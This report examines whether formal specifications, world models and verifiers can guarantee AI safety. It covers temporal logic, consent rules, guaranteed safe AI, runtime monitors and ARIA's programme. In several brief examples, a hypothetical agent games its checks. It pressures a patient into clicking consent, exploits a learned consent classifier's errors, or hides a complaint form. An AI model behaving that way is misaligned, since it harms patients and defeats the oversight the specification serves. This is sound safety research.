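# Can formal specifications capture the safety requirements of AI systems?

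## What a formal specification is and what it would have to capture

A formal specification defines, in a mathematical language, which behaviours of a system are acceptable. Because the language has an exact meaning, a machine can check whether a given behaviour complies, and can sometimes prove that every possible behaviour of the system does. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) mentions seL4, an operating-system kernel that was mathematically checked against a formal specification to give a strong guarantee against crashes. Researchers disagree about whether a formal specification can also capture what people mean when they ask for an AI system to be safe.

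A *safety requirement* is what people want a system to do or avoid for the sake of safety, before anyone has made it precise. It is easily confused with its written version. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, write from the perspective of requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system has to do and for whom. They point out that even the international standard vocabulary for software defines a requirement both as a statement that expresses a need and as a condition the product has to meet. People can give a machine only the statement, and the dispute is about how far that statement can differ from the need.

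### Traces, properties and a rule for hospital records

A specification usually sorts *traces*, which are step-by-step records of what a system does and what happens to it. *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a browser game that teaches logic, defines a trace as a sequence of sets, one per step, each containing the basic facts that are true at that step. This definition treats time as a series of whole steps, which is the prevalent approach in computer science, while philosophers and natural scientists more often treat time as continuous (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Temporal Logic*). For an AI agent that works by calling software tools, a step can be one call. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) stores each call's tool name, arguments, result and position in the sequence.

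A *property* is then a set of traces, and a system satisfies the property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set. *Model Checking* (Katoen, 2019) gives the example of a program with several threads, at most one of which may be in its "critical section" at any time. The property is the set of all traces in which two threads are never in their critical sections at the same step. Such sets are far too large to write out, so people describe them with formulas. *Temporal logic* is a family of languages for writing these formulas. It extends ordinary logic with a few operators for the order of events, such as "always", "eventually" and "since".

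Suppose an AI agent handles hospital records. It may release a patient's record only if the patient has consented and has not withdrawn the consent since. In temporal logic:

**G( release → (¬withdrawn S consent) )**

- *release*, *consent* and *withdrawn* are the basic facts. Each is true at a step if that event happens at that step.
- **¬** means "not".
- **S** means "since". "A S B" is true at a step if B was true then or at some earlier step, and A has been true at every step after that one, up to and including the present. Kamp introduced the operator in 1968, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.
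- **→** means "if … then". The whole is false only when the left side is true and the right side false, so a step without a release passes automatically.
- **G** means "globally", that is, at every step from here on. Bisping and colleagues write it as a small square.

Here are two traces of three steps each.

| Step | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | consent | consent |
| 1 | (nothing) | withdrawn |
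| 2 | release | release |

In trace A, steps 0 and 1 pass because they contain no release. Step 2 contains one, so the right side must hold there. It does, because there is a consent at step 0 and *withdrawn* is absent from steps 1 and 2, so trace A passes. Trace B also has its first release at step 2 and its only consent at step 0, but *withdrawn* appears at step 1. The right side therefore fails at step 2, and the trace fails because G requires every step to pass. If the patient had consented again between the withdrawal and the release, the trace would pass, because no withdrawal would follow the newer consent.

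This formula covers one patient and one record. A real hospital would need variables for patients and documents. In *Monitoring the GDPR?*, Arfelt, Basin and Debois translated parts of the European Union's data protection law into temporal logic. Their rule for consent has the same core: any use of a person's data requires either another legal ground or a consent that has not since been revoked. They checked their rules against the log of a foundation that awards grants, which held 12,151 events from 587 applications, and the software reported 17 violations. The log is older than the law, so the foundation did not break it. Eight of the violations were applications that the applicants had retracted but the foundation never deleted. Another was a payment that someone recorded after marking the file complete, which broke the rule as written, though hardly anybody would mind.

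Auditing a finished log is the least demanding use of a formula. Elkoussy and Perez's software also checks each tool call before the agent makes it, by adding the proposed call to the trace so far, and can block the call if it would definitely break a rule. This works for the hospital rule, which refers only to the past, but not for a rule such as "a citation must eventually follow every search", because while the trace is unfinished the citation could still come later.

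Proof is more ambitious because it has to cover traces that have not happened yet. It needs a *verifier*, a procedure that proves that a system satisfies a specification or puts a bound on how likely it is to fail. For most requirements of interest, it also needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes building AI safety on these components, argues that the model is needed because a verifier without one can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, whereas people often care about outcomes. The hospital rule concerns logged events and the agent's own calls, but "No patient comes to harm through a released record" depends on what the recipients do afterwards, so proving it requires a model of the recipients.

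### What "complete" can mean

Kaindl and Ferdigg call the incompleteness of specifications an open issue and see no general solution to it. However, "incompleteness" has at least three meanings, and arguments about formal specification go wrong when people confuse them.

A specification can be complete in the sense that it gives a verdict on every behaviour, or in the sense that everything it permits is acceptable to the people it is meant to protect, which is called *adequacy*. Logicians also call a proof system complete if it can derive every truth of the relevant kind. If a proof system is incomplete, a machine may comply with its specification even though nobody can prove this within the system. That would be a practical problem, but it is a limit on what can be proved about the specification, which could still be exactly what everyone wanted.

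It is easy to give a verdict on every behaviour, because any formula is either true or false of any finished trace in the same vocabulary. A basic fact is either in the set for a given step or it isn't. "Not A" is true exactly when A is false, "if A then B" depends only on the verdicts for A and B, and "since" and "globally" depend only on the verdicts for their parts at a finite number of steps. One can therefore work up from the smallest parts to a verdict on the whole formula. Even odd cases get a verdict, though it may not be the intended one. If the log shows a consent and a withdrawal at the same step and a release at the next, the hospital rule permits the release, because S only rules out withdrawals *after* the consent. Anyone drafting the rule probably would not have wanted that result.

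The words "in the same vocabulary" matter because the hospital rule has no term for the recipient of a record. If the agent sends one file to a surgeon and another to an insurer, the two traces are identical under the rule and get the same verdict. The rule permits sending the file to the insurer, rather than leaving that case undecided.

Greaves (2008) writes in *Is a formal specification complete?*, lecture notes on hardware design, that a complete specification might describe all allowable behaviours and prohibit the rest, but that most specifications do not do this. A list of assertions may still allow all sorts of behaviour that the designer knows to be wrong. The designer can keep adding assertions, "but when does he stop?" Greaves adds that the field has no accepted measure of coverage for specifications and no clear definition of 100 percent. A list of assertions does classify every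 behaviour, because it allows whatever it doesn't prohibit, but it is inadequate if it allows behaviour that is wrong.

The published rules on consent show how concrete a dispute about adequacy can be, since the objection is that a formula returns the wrong answer, not that it fails to return one. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, illustrate their method with a rule that a person's data may be used for a purpose only if the person has previously consented to that purpose. The rule is only an illustration, and it does not cover withdrawal, so the counterpart of trace B would pass. The consent rule of Arfelt and colleagues would catch trace B, but it does not take purpose into account. *Consent verification monitoring* (2022) criticises it for this, and also because granting and withdrawing consent always apply to data the organisation already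 holds as well as to new data. A more flexible rule would allow them to apply to new data only.

Under the recitals of the EU law, consent should be an indication of agreement that is "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" (quoted in *Model-Checking the Implementation of Consent*, 2024). A log contains only an event labelled *consent*. In the grant foundation's case, Arfelt and colleagues treated the arrival of an application as consent, because applicants could not submit the form without ticking a box. That was a reasonable decision, but they made it outside the logic. Kaindl and Ferdigg use the term "grounding" for tying a formal term to something in the world, and they expect this step to leave loopholes however exact the logic is.

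### Where a verified system can still go wrong

Russell and colleagues write that a theorem about a verified agent has the form "if the environment satisfies the assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies the requirements ψ". An agent can have a correct proof of such a theorem and still do harm, either because φ is false in the real environment or because ψ fails to rule out the harmful behaviour.

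φ may be false of the world. Suppose the proof for the hospital agent assumes that every withdrawal reaches the log. A patient phones the ward, a nurse notes the withdrawal on paper, and the agent releases the record an hour later. The proof contains no error. It simply was not about this hospital.

ψ may also fail to express what people wanted. Russell and colleagues borrow a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. Because it can empty its own container, it repeatedly dumps the dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. Similarly, an agent under pressure to release records could message a patient every ten minutes until she clicks "I agree", and every trace it produced would satisfy the hospital rule. Tightening the rule does not reliably help, because a rule that forbade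 all releases would permit the agent to withhold a record from a surgeon in an emergency.

This second kind of failure is *misspecification*: the system meets its specification but still produces a result people did not want. It differs from *non-compliance*, as in trace B, where the system breaks the specification, whether or not the specification was good. The line between a false assumption φ and a bad requirement ψ is less sharp. Russell and colleagues note that a requirement may be harmless while the assumptions hold and do damage only when those assumptions fail.

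A better proof can't rule out misspecification. Proving that ψ leads to beneficial behaviour requires a separate formal statement of "beneficial", and, as Russell and colleagues observe, none exists. If somebody wrote one, β, a verifier could perhaps show that whatever satisfies ψ also satisfies β. But β would itself be a formal specification, and someone would still have to establish whether it permits only what people find acceptable. *Intent Formalization* (2026) likewise concludes that, for ordinary software written by AI, the user is the only oracle for the correctness of a specification.

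Machines can still help with the comparison. It is easy to prove that any trace satisfying the hospital rule also satisfies the weaker rule "no release without some earlier consent", and trace B is a counterexample to the reverse. A person who sees trace B can then choose between the two rules. Hublet and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. Their software can check whether a rule is enforceable, meaning that some supervising program could keep the system within it. Legal experts judge whether the rule captures an acceptable reading of the law.

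### Reward functions and written guidelines

Developers can also use a reward function to tell an AI system what they want. The function assigns a number to what the system does, and training pushes the system to increase that number. Dalrymple and colleagues treat a bounded reward function as a special case of a safety specification. They list things that specifications can express and reward functions typically cannot, such as what would have happened had the system acted otherwise, or properties that compare several traces. They also insist that it must be possible to satisfy a specification completely. A system that has done so has no reason to push further, unlike the vacuum cleaner, whose reward has no ceiling.

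People can turn formulas into rewards, and the conversion changes their character. Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a weight and define a compliance score:

score = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules ÷ total weight of all rules)

Elkoussy and Perez used the score as the main part of the reward in training a small language model. The model's accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5 on task patterns absent from the training data, so the method seems to teach procedure, at least on their synthetic tasks. But if the hospital rule had a weight of 1 in a total of 20, an agent that leaked a record and did everything else properly would score 0.95, even though its trace fails the specification. The logic also gives no way to choose the weights, as Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge.

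Developers also write natural-language specifications, such as a constitution or a model specification, to describe the intended behaviour. Such a document can require "genuine" consent, and a sensible reader will see that the patient who gave in after the fortieth message did not give it. But the verdict then depends on the reader, so two readers may disagree about a case, and a verifier has no fixed set of traces to work with. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. Prose interpreted by an opaque AI system is at level 2, and a hand-written formal rule for a limited property, such as the hospital rule, is at level 3. Level 7 is a specification that encodes everything humans might want in every context. The ranking does not measure how likely each approach is to succeed.

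That leaves three questions. The first is adequacy: for which safety requirements, if any, can people write a ψ that permits only what they would accept? The second is when to settle the wording. A verifier cannot start until somebody has done so, yet the objection about purpose came only after Arfelt and colleagues had published their consent rule. A hospital may have to decide whether and when to stop revising. The third is whose judgment the rule should follow, since people differ in what they find acceptable. One patient wants her family to decide who sees her file, and another would regard that as a betrayal. The hospital rule uses the word *consent* for both, and someone has to decide whether it covers a signature from the patient's brother.

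## The case that safety can be specified well enough to prove

Dalrymple and colleagues think people can specify enough of what matters to base AI safety on proof, without first writing down everything people want. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. AI developers still rely mainly on testing, which can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day. Even good test results are a reliable guide to future safety only if conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are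 used to them.

### What makes a system "guaranteed safe"

Dalrymple and colleagues call their alternative *guaranteed safe AI*. A system qualifies if it has a quantitative safety guarantee based on a specification, a world model and a verifier. The specification has to encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model has to cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification.

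The formal version of the definition uses four objects:

- The **policy** π describes how the AI system behaves. For every history of observations and actions, it gives the probability of each possible next action.
- The **world model** m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
- The **specification** ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model.
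- The **verifier** V computes or estimates that number.

The system is guaranteed safe if the verifier's result for π and m lies in a range that people have declared permissible. For the hospital agent, ψ(π, m) could be the probability that it releases at least one record without valid consent in a given month, and the permissible range could be 0 to 0.0001. The consent rule only classifies individual traces as good or bad, whereas this ψ measures how likely a bad trace is.

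The world model returns a set of distributions because nobody knows the odds of some events. It may not be possible to model a nurse both accurately and readably, but the model can instead allow for everything the nurse might do, and the verifier then has to check the specification for each possibility. A model that includes every behaviour the real system could show, and perhaps more, is a *sound overapproximation*, and a proof of safety relative to it also holds for the real system. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true without being exact. But a model that allows too much is useless. If it allows nurses to log consents that no patient gave, no verifier can prove that every release had a patient's real consent, however careful the agent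 is.

Guarantees also differ in strength. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proof can establish a fact, for example that two subsystems never run at the same time, or a bound, for example that a component has at most a 1 percent chance of exceeding 15°C. A weaker kind of proof shows only that an estimate would become correct if the computation ran for long enough. The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows this weaker kind. However, Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where a finite computation gives a usable bound.

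### The ladder of specifications

Their full ranking of specifications has eight levels, again ordered by how much safety each kind would give. The hospital examples in this table are added for illustration.

| Level | Kind of specification | Example for the hospital agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agent releases whatever its training has led it to release |
| 1 | Human judges rely on their intuitions | A panel looks at a sample of releases |
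| 2 | Prose that an opaque AI system interprets | "Release records only with genuine consent" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The consent rule |
| 4 | Logical formulas with learned components for some concepts | The consent rule, with a neural network deciding what counts as consent |
| 5 | Formal parts that an AI system writes and people audit | Hundreds of rules drafted from health law, each checked by a lawyer |
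| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A formal definition of harm to patients |
| 7 | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | A text that also settles every other question the agent could face |

Levels 0 and 1 contain no formal specification and level 2 has only prose, so on a plain reading of the definition, guarantees can start at level 3. Level 4 is harder to place because part of the specification's meaning is encoded in a network that nobody can read. The definition does not require level 7.

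They don't need level 7, mainly because the right specification depends on what the system is for. A general-purpose assistant may need a broad definition of harm, but a system with one task usually needs only a definition of safety for that task. Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write such specifications, for instance to keep robots from colliding. Dalrymple and colleagues also list targets that need no complex specification, such as computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that work only inside a permitted area, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens.

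How hard it is to specify a safe synthesiser depends on the requirement chosen. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, the rule is easy to write. The paper also describes a more ambitious DNA-screening system, which has to reject any sequence that *could* be used to make a pathogen or a toxic chemical. Specifying that requires a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Proofs are much easier with the fixed list, but the ambitious version is closer to what people want from a safe synthesiser.

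They don't regard level 6 as hopeless either, and sketch a formal definition of harm in an appendix. The definition assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and assigns the situation a default utility, which represents what is normal or expected there. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some other action would have led to a better one. Suppose the hospital agent withholds a record from a surgeon, and the patient ends up at 0.4 when releasing it would have led to 0.8. If the default is 0.7, because patients in a working hospital can expect to be treated properly, withholding the record was harmful. If the default is whatever would have happened had the agent done nothing, it is also 0.4, and there was no harm. The definition is exact in both cases, so any disagreement about whether the agent caused harm is about which default to use.

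Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme on these methods, gives an example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. An agent that withheld every record would meet this specification. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and say that applying it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

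They add that the difficulty is not unique to their approach, since most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should be optimised for. This is a fair point about reward functions, because a developer who trains an agent on a reward has also turned a safety requirement into mathematics, often with less scrutiny. They also expect AI systems to make specifications easier to write, for example by finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results, as the two consent rules do on trace B.

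### Ways to make the specification smaller

Much of the case depends on techniques that avoid the hardest parts of the task.

One approach is to specify the whole system rather than its components. Nobody has a formal definition of what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in an image, because that would require a mathematical description of how pedestrians look. But people can define what it means for a car not to hit a pedestrian, in terms of positions and speeds. Seshia, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argued for this system-level approach in earlier work. The verifier still needs some assumption about how often the recogniser fails and what the car does when that happens. Engineers can try to infer such assumptions automatically from the system-level requirement, without defining "pedestrian" in terms of pixels.

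It also helps to forbid bad states instead of describing good ones. Suppose a drone carries blood samples between two hospitals. Its target is the landing pad, and the airspace over a school is off limits. The *reach-avoid problem* is to find a controller that brings the drone to the target without entering the forbidden region first, and to prove that it succeeds with at least a given probability. With U for "until", the specification is short:

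**¬forbidden U target**

Nobody has to rank the possible flights or say what makes one of them good. The proof can be compact too. Among the kinds of evidence that a system meets its specification, Ammann lists *reach-avoid supermartingales*. These are functions that assign a non-negative number to every state, which one can think of as a danger score. For a success probability of 99 percent, the score has to meet three conditions:

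1. It is at most 1 where the drone starts.
2. It is at least 100 everywhere in the forbidden region.
3. Until the drone reaches the target or the score reaches 100, the score falls at each step by at least some fixed amount on average.

The drone enters the forbidden region with a probability of at most 1 percent. If the chance of the score ever reaching 100 were higher than that, the average score at the end of the flight would be above 1, which is impossible because the score starts at 1 or less and only falls on average. The drone also can't circle forever, because a score that keeps falling by a fixed amount would eventually become negative. Developers can train a neural network to find such a function. Ammann notes that checking such a certificate is far easier than finding it, so an untrusted AI system can do the search.

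The specification still rules out only the states that the map marks as forbidden. If residents object to flights over their gardens at night and nobody marked the gardens, a system can be proved to meet the specification and still make those flights.

A backup controller reduces how far ahead the verifier has to check. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the black-box simplex architecture, which combines an advanced controller (which can be a neural network of any size) with a simpler, more conservative backup. The verifier looks a short way ahead, at least two steps, and checks whether the backup could still return the system to safety from there. It doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller will always keep the system safe. If the check passes, the advanced controller may act. Otherwise, the backup takes over at once, and the previous check has already established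 that it can restore safety. As long as the system starts in a recoverable state and the world model is right, the system stays in recoverable states.

Switching to a backup controller requires a safe state to return to. Shutting down is often unsafe, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out for a self-driving car in use, so the backup has to do something sensible instead. In their example, the full set of driving rules applies in the scenarios engineers designed the car for, and the backup maintains a smaller core of safety rules outside them. The idea works less well for the hospital agent, because no backup controller can recall a record once an insurer has read it. The check has to come before the release, so people still have to specify which releases are acceptable.

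Another option is a *conservative condition*, which is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The hospital could allow the agent to send records only to the patients themselves. This would block many harmless releases, but nobody would have to define which outside recipients are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a far broader condition for advanced AI, that the system has no incentive to influence any part of the outside world.

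A conservative condition differs from a *proxy*, which is something easy to measure that usually correlates with safety. A hospital might use the number of complaints as a proxy for harm. The two may normally rise and fall together, but an agent that tries to minimise complaints could make the complaint form harder to find. Dalrymple and colleagues call this Goodhart's law. A condition that really is sufficient for safety can't be gamed like this, because no behaviour can satisfy it and still be unsafe. But someone has to show that the condition is sufficient, and this is easy to get wrong. In the surgeon's case, sending records only to patients protects privacy but could kill someone who arrives unconscious.

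Finally, a formula can contain *learned predicates*. The hospital could keep its rule and use a neural network to determine whether *consent* is true at a step, based on the whole exchange with the patient. The network might learn to reject consent from the patient who clicked "I agree" after the fortieth message, which no simple rule about log entries would do. An auditor can still read and check the logical structure around the network.

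But the proof then concerns what the network labels as consent. An agent under pressure to release records would have a reason to find messages that the network wrongly labels as consent, and the verifier would count each of those releases as compliant. Learning a whole specification from human behaviour raises further problems, which Dalrymple and colleagues discuss for reward functions. Even unlimited data from most sources would fit several reward functions, and the learned function is usually unreadable. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, so that the guarantee does not depend on a single guess.

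### How long a proof stays good

All of these techniques depend on the world model, and the world model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this. Suppose a verifier has proved, relative to the model, that a system satisfies its specification for n steps, and suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the system will satisfy the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

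**(1 − ε)ⁿ**

The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. If it is right there, it is right at the second step with probability at least 1 − ε, so it is right at both with probability at least (1 − ε)². By the same reasoning, it is right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the proof applies if it is right at every step.

| Error per step (ε) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
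|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.00001 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A deployment with ten times as many steps needs a model ten times as reliable to keep the same confidence. A controller that acts ten times per second completes 1,000 steps in under two minutes, whereas an agent that handles one request a day would take almost three years.

These figures are lower limits. A system with a confidence of 0.37 may fail in fewer than 63 percent of cases, since the model can be wrong about something harmless. However, the derivation assumes that ε holds at every step *given that the model has been right so far*. If people know only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guaranteed figure is 1 − nε. With ε = 0.001, that is 0.90 for 100 steps but zero for 1,000.

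Dalrymple and colleagues recommend deploying a system for a limited period if a longer guarantee is too hard to get. When the period ends, the system either passes a new verification or switches to a safe mode. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that how long a period can be verified is still an open question, but argues that even short periods would help a lot.

Shorter periods don't help by themselves. Ten periods of 100 steps, each with a confidence of 0.90, give 0.37 for the whole thousand, the same as before. To raise that figure, something has to improve between or during the periods. For example, engineers might correct the model with new data, or a runtime monitor might detect that observations no longer match the model's predictions and switch to the backup. The approach therefore relies heavily on the monitor detecting errors before they do damage.

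Overapproximation also helps, because weaker predictions are wrong less often. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" is a safer prediction than "the temperature will be 43 degrees". But people have to estimate ε from experience, because a proof that assumes the model is correct can't show how often it is wrong. The bound also covers only false assumptions about the world, not mistakes in the specification.

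### Smaller claims for proof

Proofs can be useful even if nobody ever formally specifies harm. If its assumptions hold, a proof guarantees that the implementation matches its specification exactly, though the specification itself may still be wrong. On this more modest view, formal verification is one of several layers of defence.

There is good evidence that this layer works. Ammann reports that in the HACMS programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Proofs about software normally assume that the hardware behaves as described.

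On this view, the proofs can be about the code an AI system produces rather than the system itself. People could write a specification and let the AI act only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets it. A small, trusted program would check the proof before the code runs. For a sorting routine, a formula can express nearly everything the user wants. Sometimes an existing program supplies much of the specification. In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, an AI system translates a program from C into Rust and has to show that the new program is equivalent to the old one in the relevant respects. Any unnoticed mistakes in the old program then become part of the specification.

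Another way to lower the ambition is to keep human values out of the top-level specification. Large specifications are risky because their parts interact. With 20 concerns there are 190 pairs, and a proof may have to deal with each one. Human values would be especially bad to include because they did not evolve to be easy to formalise. Software verification can avoid this kind of complexity. If engineers prove that a whole device produces the right outputs, the definition of the programming language inside it becomes an intermediate step of the proof. An error in that definition will either break the proof or not matter for the outputs, so people only have to audit the statement about the outputs.

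By analogy, an AI system could build detailed models of people and prove that these models serve a simpler overall goal that never mentions people. This requires finding a simpler goal that implies people are protected. A compiler or processor usually has a simpler goal of this kind, because users care about the outputs. The hospital has no obvious equivalent, because the requirement is about its patients, and a goal that left them out would have to protect them as a side effect.

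In *Position*, a workshop paper on formal methods as a foundation for safe AI, Singh and Chawla want to apply these methods to the trained model itself. They would use them to prove that the model has desired safety properties, to guide its training towards those properties, and to explain its inner workings reliably. They argue that this gives stronger grounds for trust than intuition, bug-finding or benchmarks can. The first two uses require someone to supply the desired properties, so the paper's case is strongest where people already agree on a property but don't know whether the model has it.

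### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. According to Ammann, the original plan in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI can do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that first verifies the AI's outputs.

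The plan has since changed considerably. In ARIA's 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the capabilities the team was supposed to build would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the programme's tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple proposed a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration, because power grids and water systems now use internet connections instead of dedicated wires.

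ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for applications that control physical systems. The agency says on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the pace of AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not be made openly available. Existing projects in this area could run to their scheduled end. In one of them, on pharmaceutical supply chains, the team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes. Dalrymple became technical advisor, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

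In a plan of May 2026, Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and turns to making society more resilient. The plan starts with cybersecurity and moves on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. The programme is due to end in late 2027. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed an open call for cybersecurity work and several active theory projects, including one at the University of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic.

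ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the politics of deployment, so they are not evidence that its researchers tried to specify safety and failed. But they move the programme's first demonstrations into software, where specifications are easiest to write, and postpone the harder test of whether the method works for AI systems that act in the physical world. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore also funding tools that help people state what they want and find the edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification.

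## The case that the most important requirements have no formal specification

AI is making proofs easier to produce. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that the success rate of automated verification had risen from 68 to 96 percent in one year. AI systems that had to write verified programs succeeded 82 percent of the time in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and 27 percent of the time in Lean, which mathematicians also use for proofs. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that researches formal methods for clients such as DARPA, predicts that engineers could quickly verify every compiler and operating-system kernel and then get stuck, because nobody can write a precise and coherent specification for most other systems.

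The essay distinguishes expensive problems from difficult ones. Suppose aliens threaten to destroy humanity unless they receive a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. Enough mathematicians with enough money could probably deliver it, since researchers have already built a verified compiler. If the aliens demanded a verified web browser instead, the mathematicians wouldn't know where to start, because nobody can say in formal terms what a browser is.

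### Five traits of systems that are easy to specify

Galois lists five traits that the most useful formal specifications tend to have, and names compilers among the systems that naturally fit them. The table's entries for both systems are illustrations.

| Trait | Compiler | General AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Mathematically clean:** fairly simple mathematical notions are enough to write it | The translated program must behave as the source program does | "Don't help people harm others" contains no term with a mathematical definition |
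| **Easy to reason about:** people or tools can use it to understand the system | One can work out what a given program should do after translation | Nobody can derive from the requirement whether a particular answer about medicines is acceptable |
| **Encapsulated:** the system has a clear boundary, and the specification describes what happens there | Source code goes in and machine code comes out | Text goes in and out, but any harm happens later and elsewhere |
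| **Broadly agreed:** designers and users accept it as a good description | Hardly anybody wants a compiler that changes what a program does | Users, developers and governments disagree about what it should refuse |
| **Stable under change:** it changes little when the system does | A faster translation method leaves it as it was | Access to email brings requirements that nobody had thought about |

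Even a compiler is harder to specify than it looks, because "behave as the source program does" presupposes a formal definition of the programming language. Cerberus, a highly accurate model of C, took several person-years of building, testing and discussion (Dodds, 2024, *Proofs in the Wild*). But people agreed on what to model, and the work converged.

Dodds, a principal scientist at Galois, also ranks systems by how hard they are to specify. Cryptographic algorithms are the easiest, followed by operating systems, document formats, physical control systems (such as nuclear reactors), web browsers and AI tools for chemical synthesis. General conversational AI is the hardest. He says industry only really has examples of the first two.

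Two requirements from his slides are about equally short in English, but one is much harder to specify formally. The first, "Data should not flow from high to low security domains," applies to an operating system. Engineers can label all data with a security level, describe each operation in logic and prove that none of them moves data to a lower level. The second, "Do not generate chemicals that harm humans," requires a detailed model of chemistry and human biology, and a definition of "harm" that reflects law and social convention. It also has to cover chemicals that are harmless until combined.

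The five traits don't mark a permanent boundary. They fit the successes so well partly because they describe what the successes have in common, and according to the essay, compilers and kernels are easy to specify only with tools that took half a century to develop. Few people have also tried the harder cases. Dodds guesses, with low confidence, that fewer than 1,000 engineers in American industry focus on proofs. Better evidence comes from a case that experts did work on for years.

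### What happened when researchers formalised PDF

HACMS, the DARPA programme behind the verified helicopter, found that parsers account for a significant share of software vulnerabilities. A parser is the code that turns a document or data stream into data in a computer's memory, and an attacker can build a document that makes a faulty parser run malicious code. DARPA's *SafeDocuments (SafeDocs) Program* (2025) describes a follow-up in which researchers would model file formats down to the raw data, generate parsers automatically from these models and formally verify them. Such a parser would reject malicious and invalid documents before they could do damage.

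PDF looked easy to formalise because it has a well-maintained public standard, a huge number of existing files and about 60 viewers. Galois spent several years formalising it in DaeDaLus, a language its researchers built for the purpose. They worked closely with the PDF Association, the industry body that coordinates the standard, and tested their definition on millions of cases.

The work uncovered gaps in the standard. Galois's *Room for Disagreement* describes one that dated from the first version of PDF in 1993. A PDF can store a small image directly in a page's content and label each of the image's settings with a full name or an abbreviation, such as "Width" or "W". The standard, 1,000 pages of English, did not specify what a viewer should do if a file contained both, with different values. Galois's researchers noticed this when they tried to shorten their formal definition by treating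 the two names as one. A test file with eight images, six of which had such conflicts, looked very different across prominent viewers.

The PDF Association could reasonably have declared such files invalid or said that the last value counts, but it decided that the abbreviation takes precedence. Logic alone could not determine which option to choose, but the attempt to write a formula showed the association that it had a choice to make.

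Malformed files were a bigger problem. When a PDF doesn't open, people tend to blame the PDF reader rather than the program that produced the file, so every reader tries to repair mistakes, each slightly differently. Galois reports that in a large collection, some files are clearly bad because somebody malformed them to exploit a vulnerability, and others are clearly good because they follow the standard closely. The researchers could not classify the majority as either.

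*PolyDoc* (Anantharaman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2023) found a similar grey area in 58,906 PDF files collected from a network that screens files for malware. Malicious files contained many more malformations than benign ones, but the benign files had some too. The sample was not typical, since more than 60 percent of the files had high threat scores. Still, it suggests that a parser that rejects every malformation would stop many attacks but also some harmless documents. According to the PDF Association, 20 percent of existing files use features newer than their stated PDF version.

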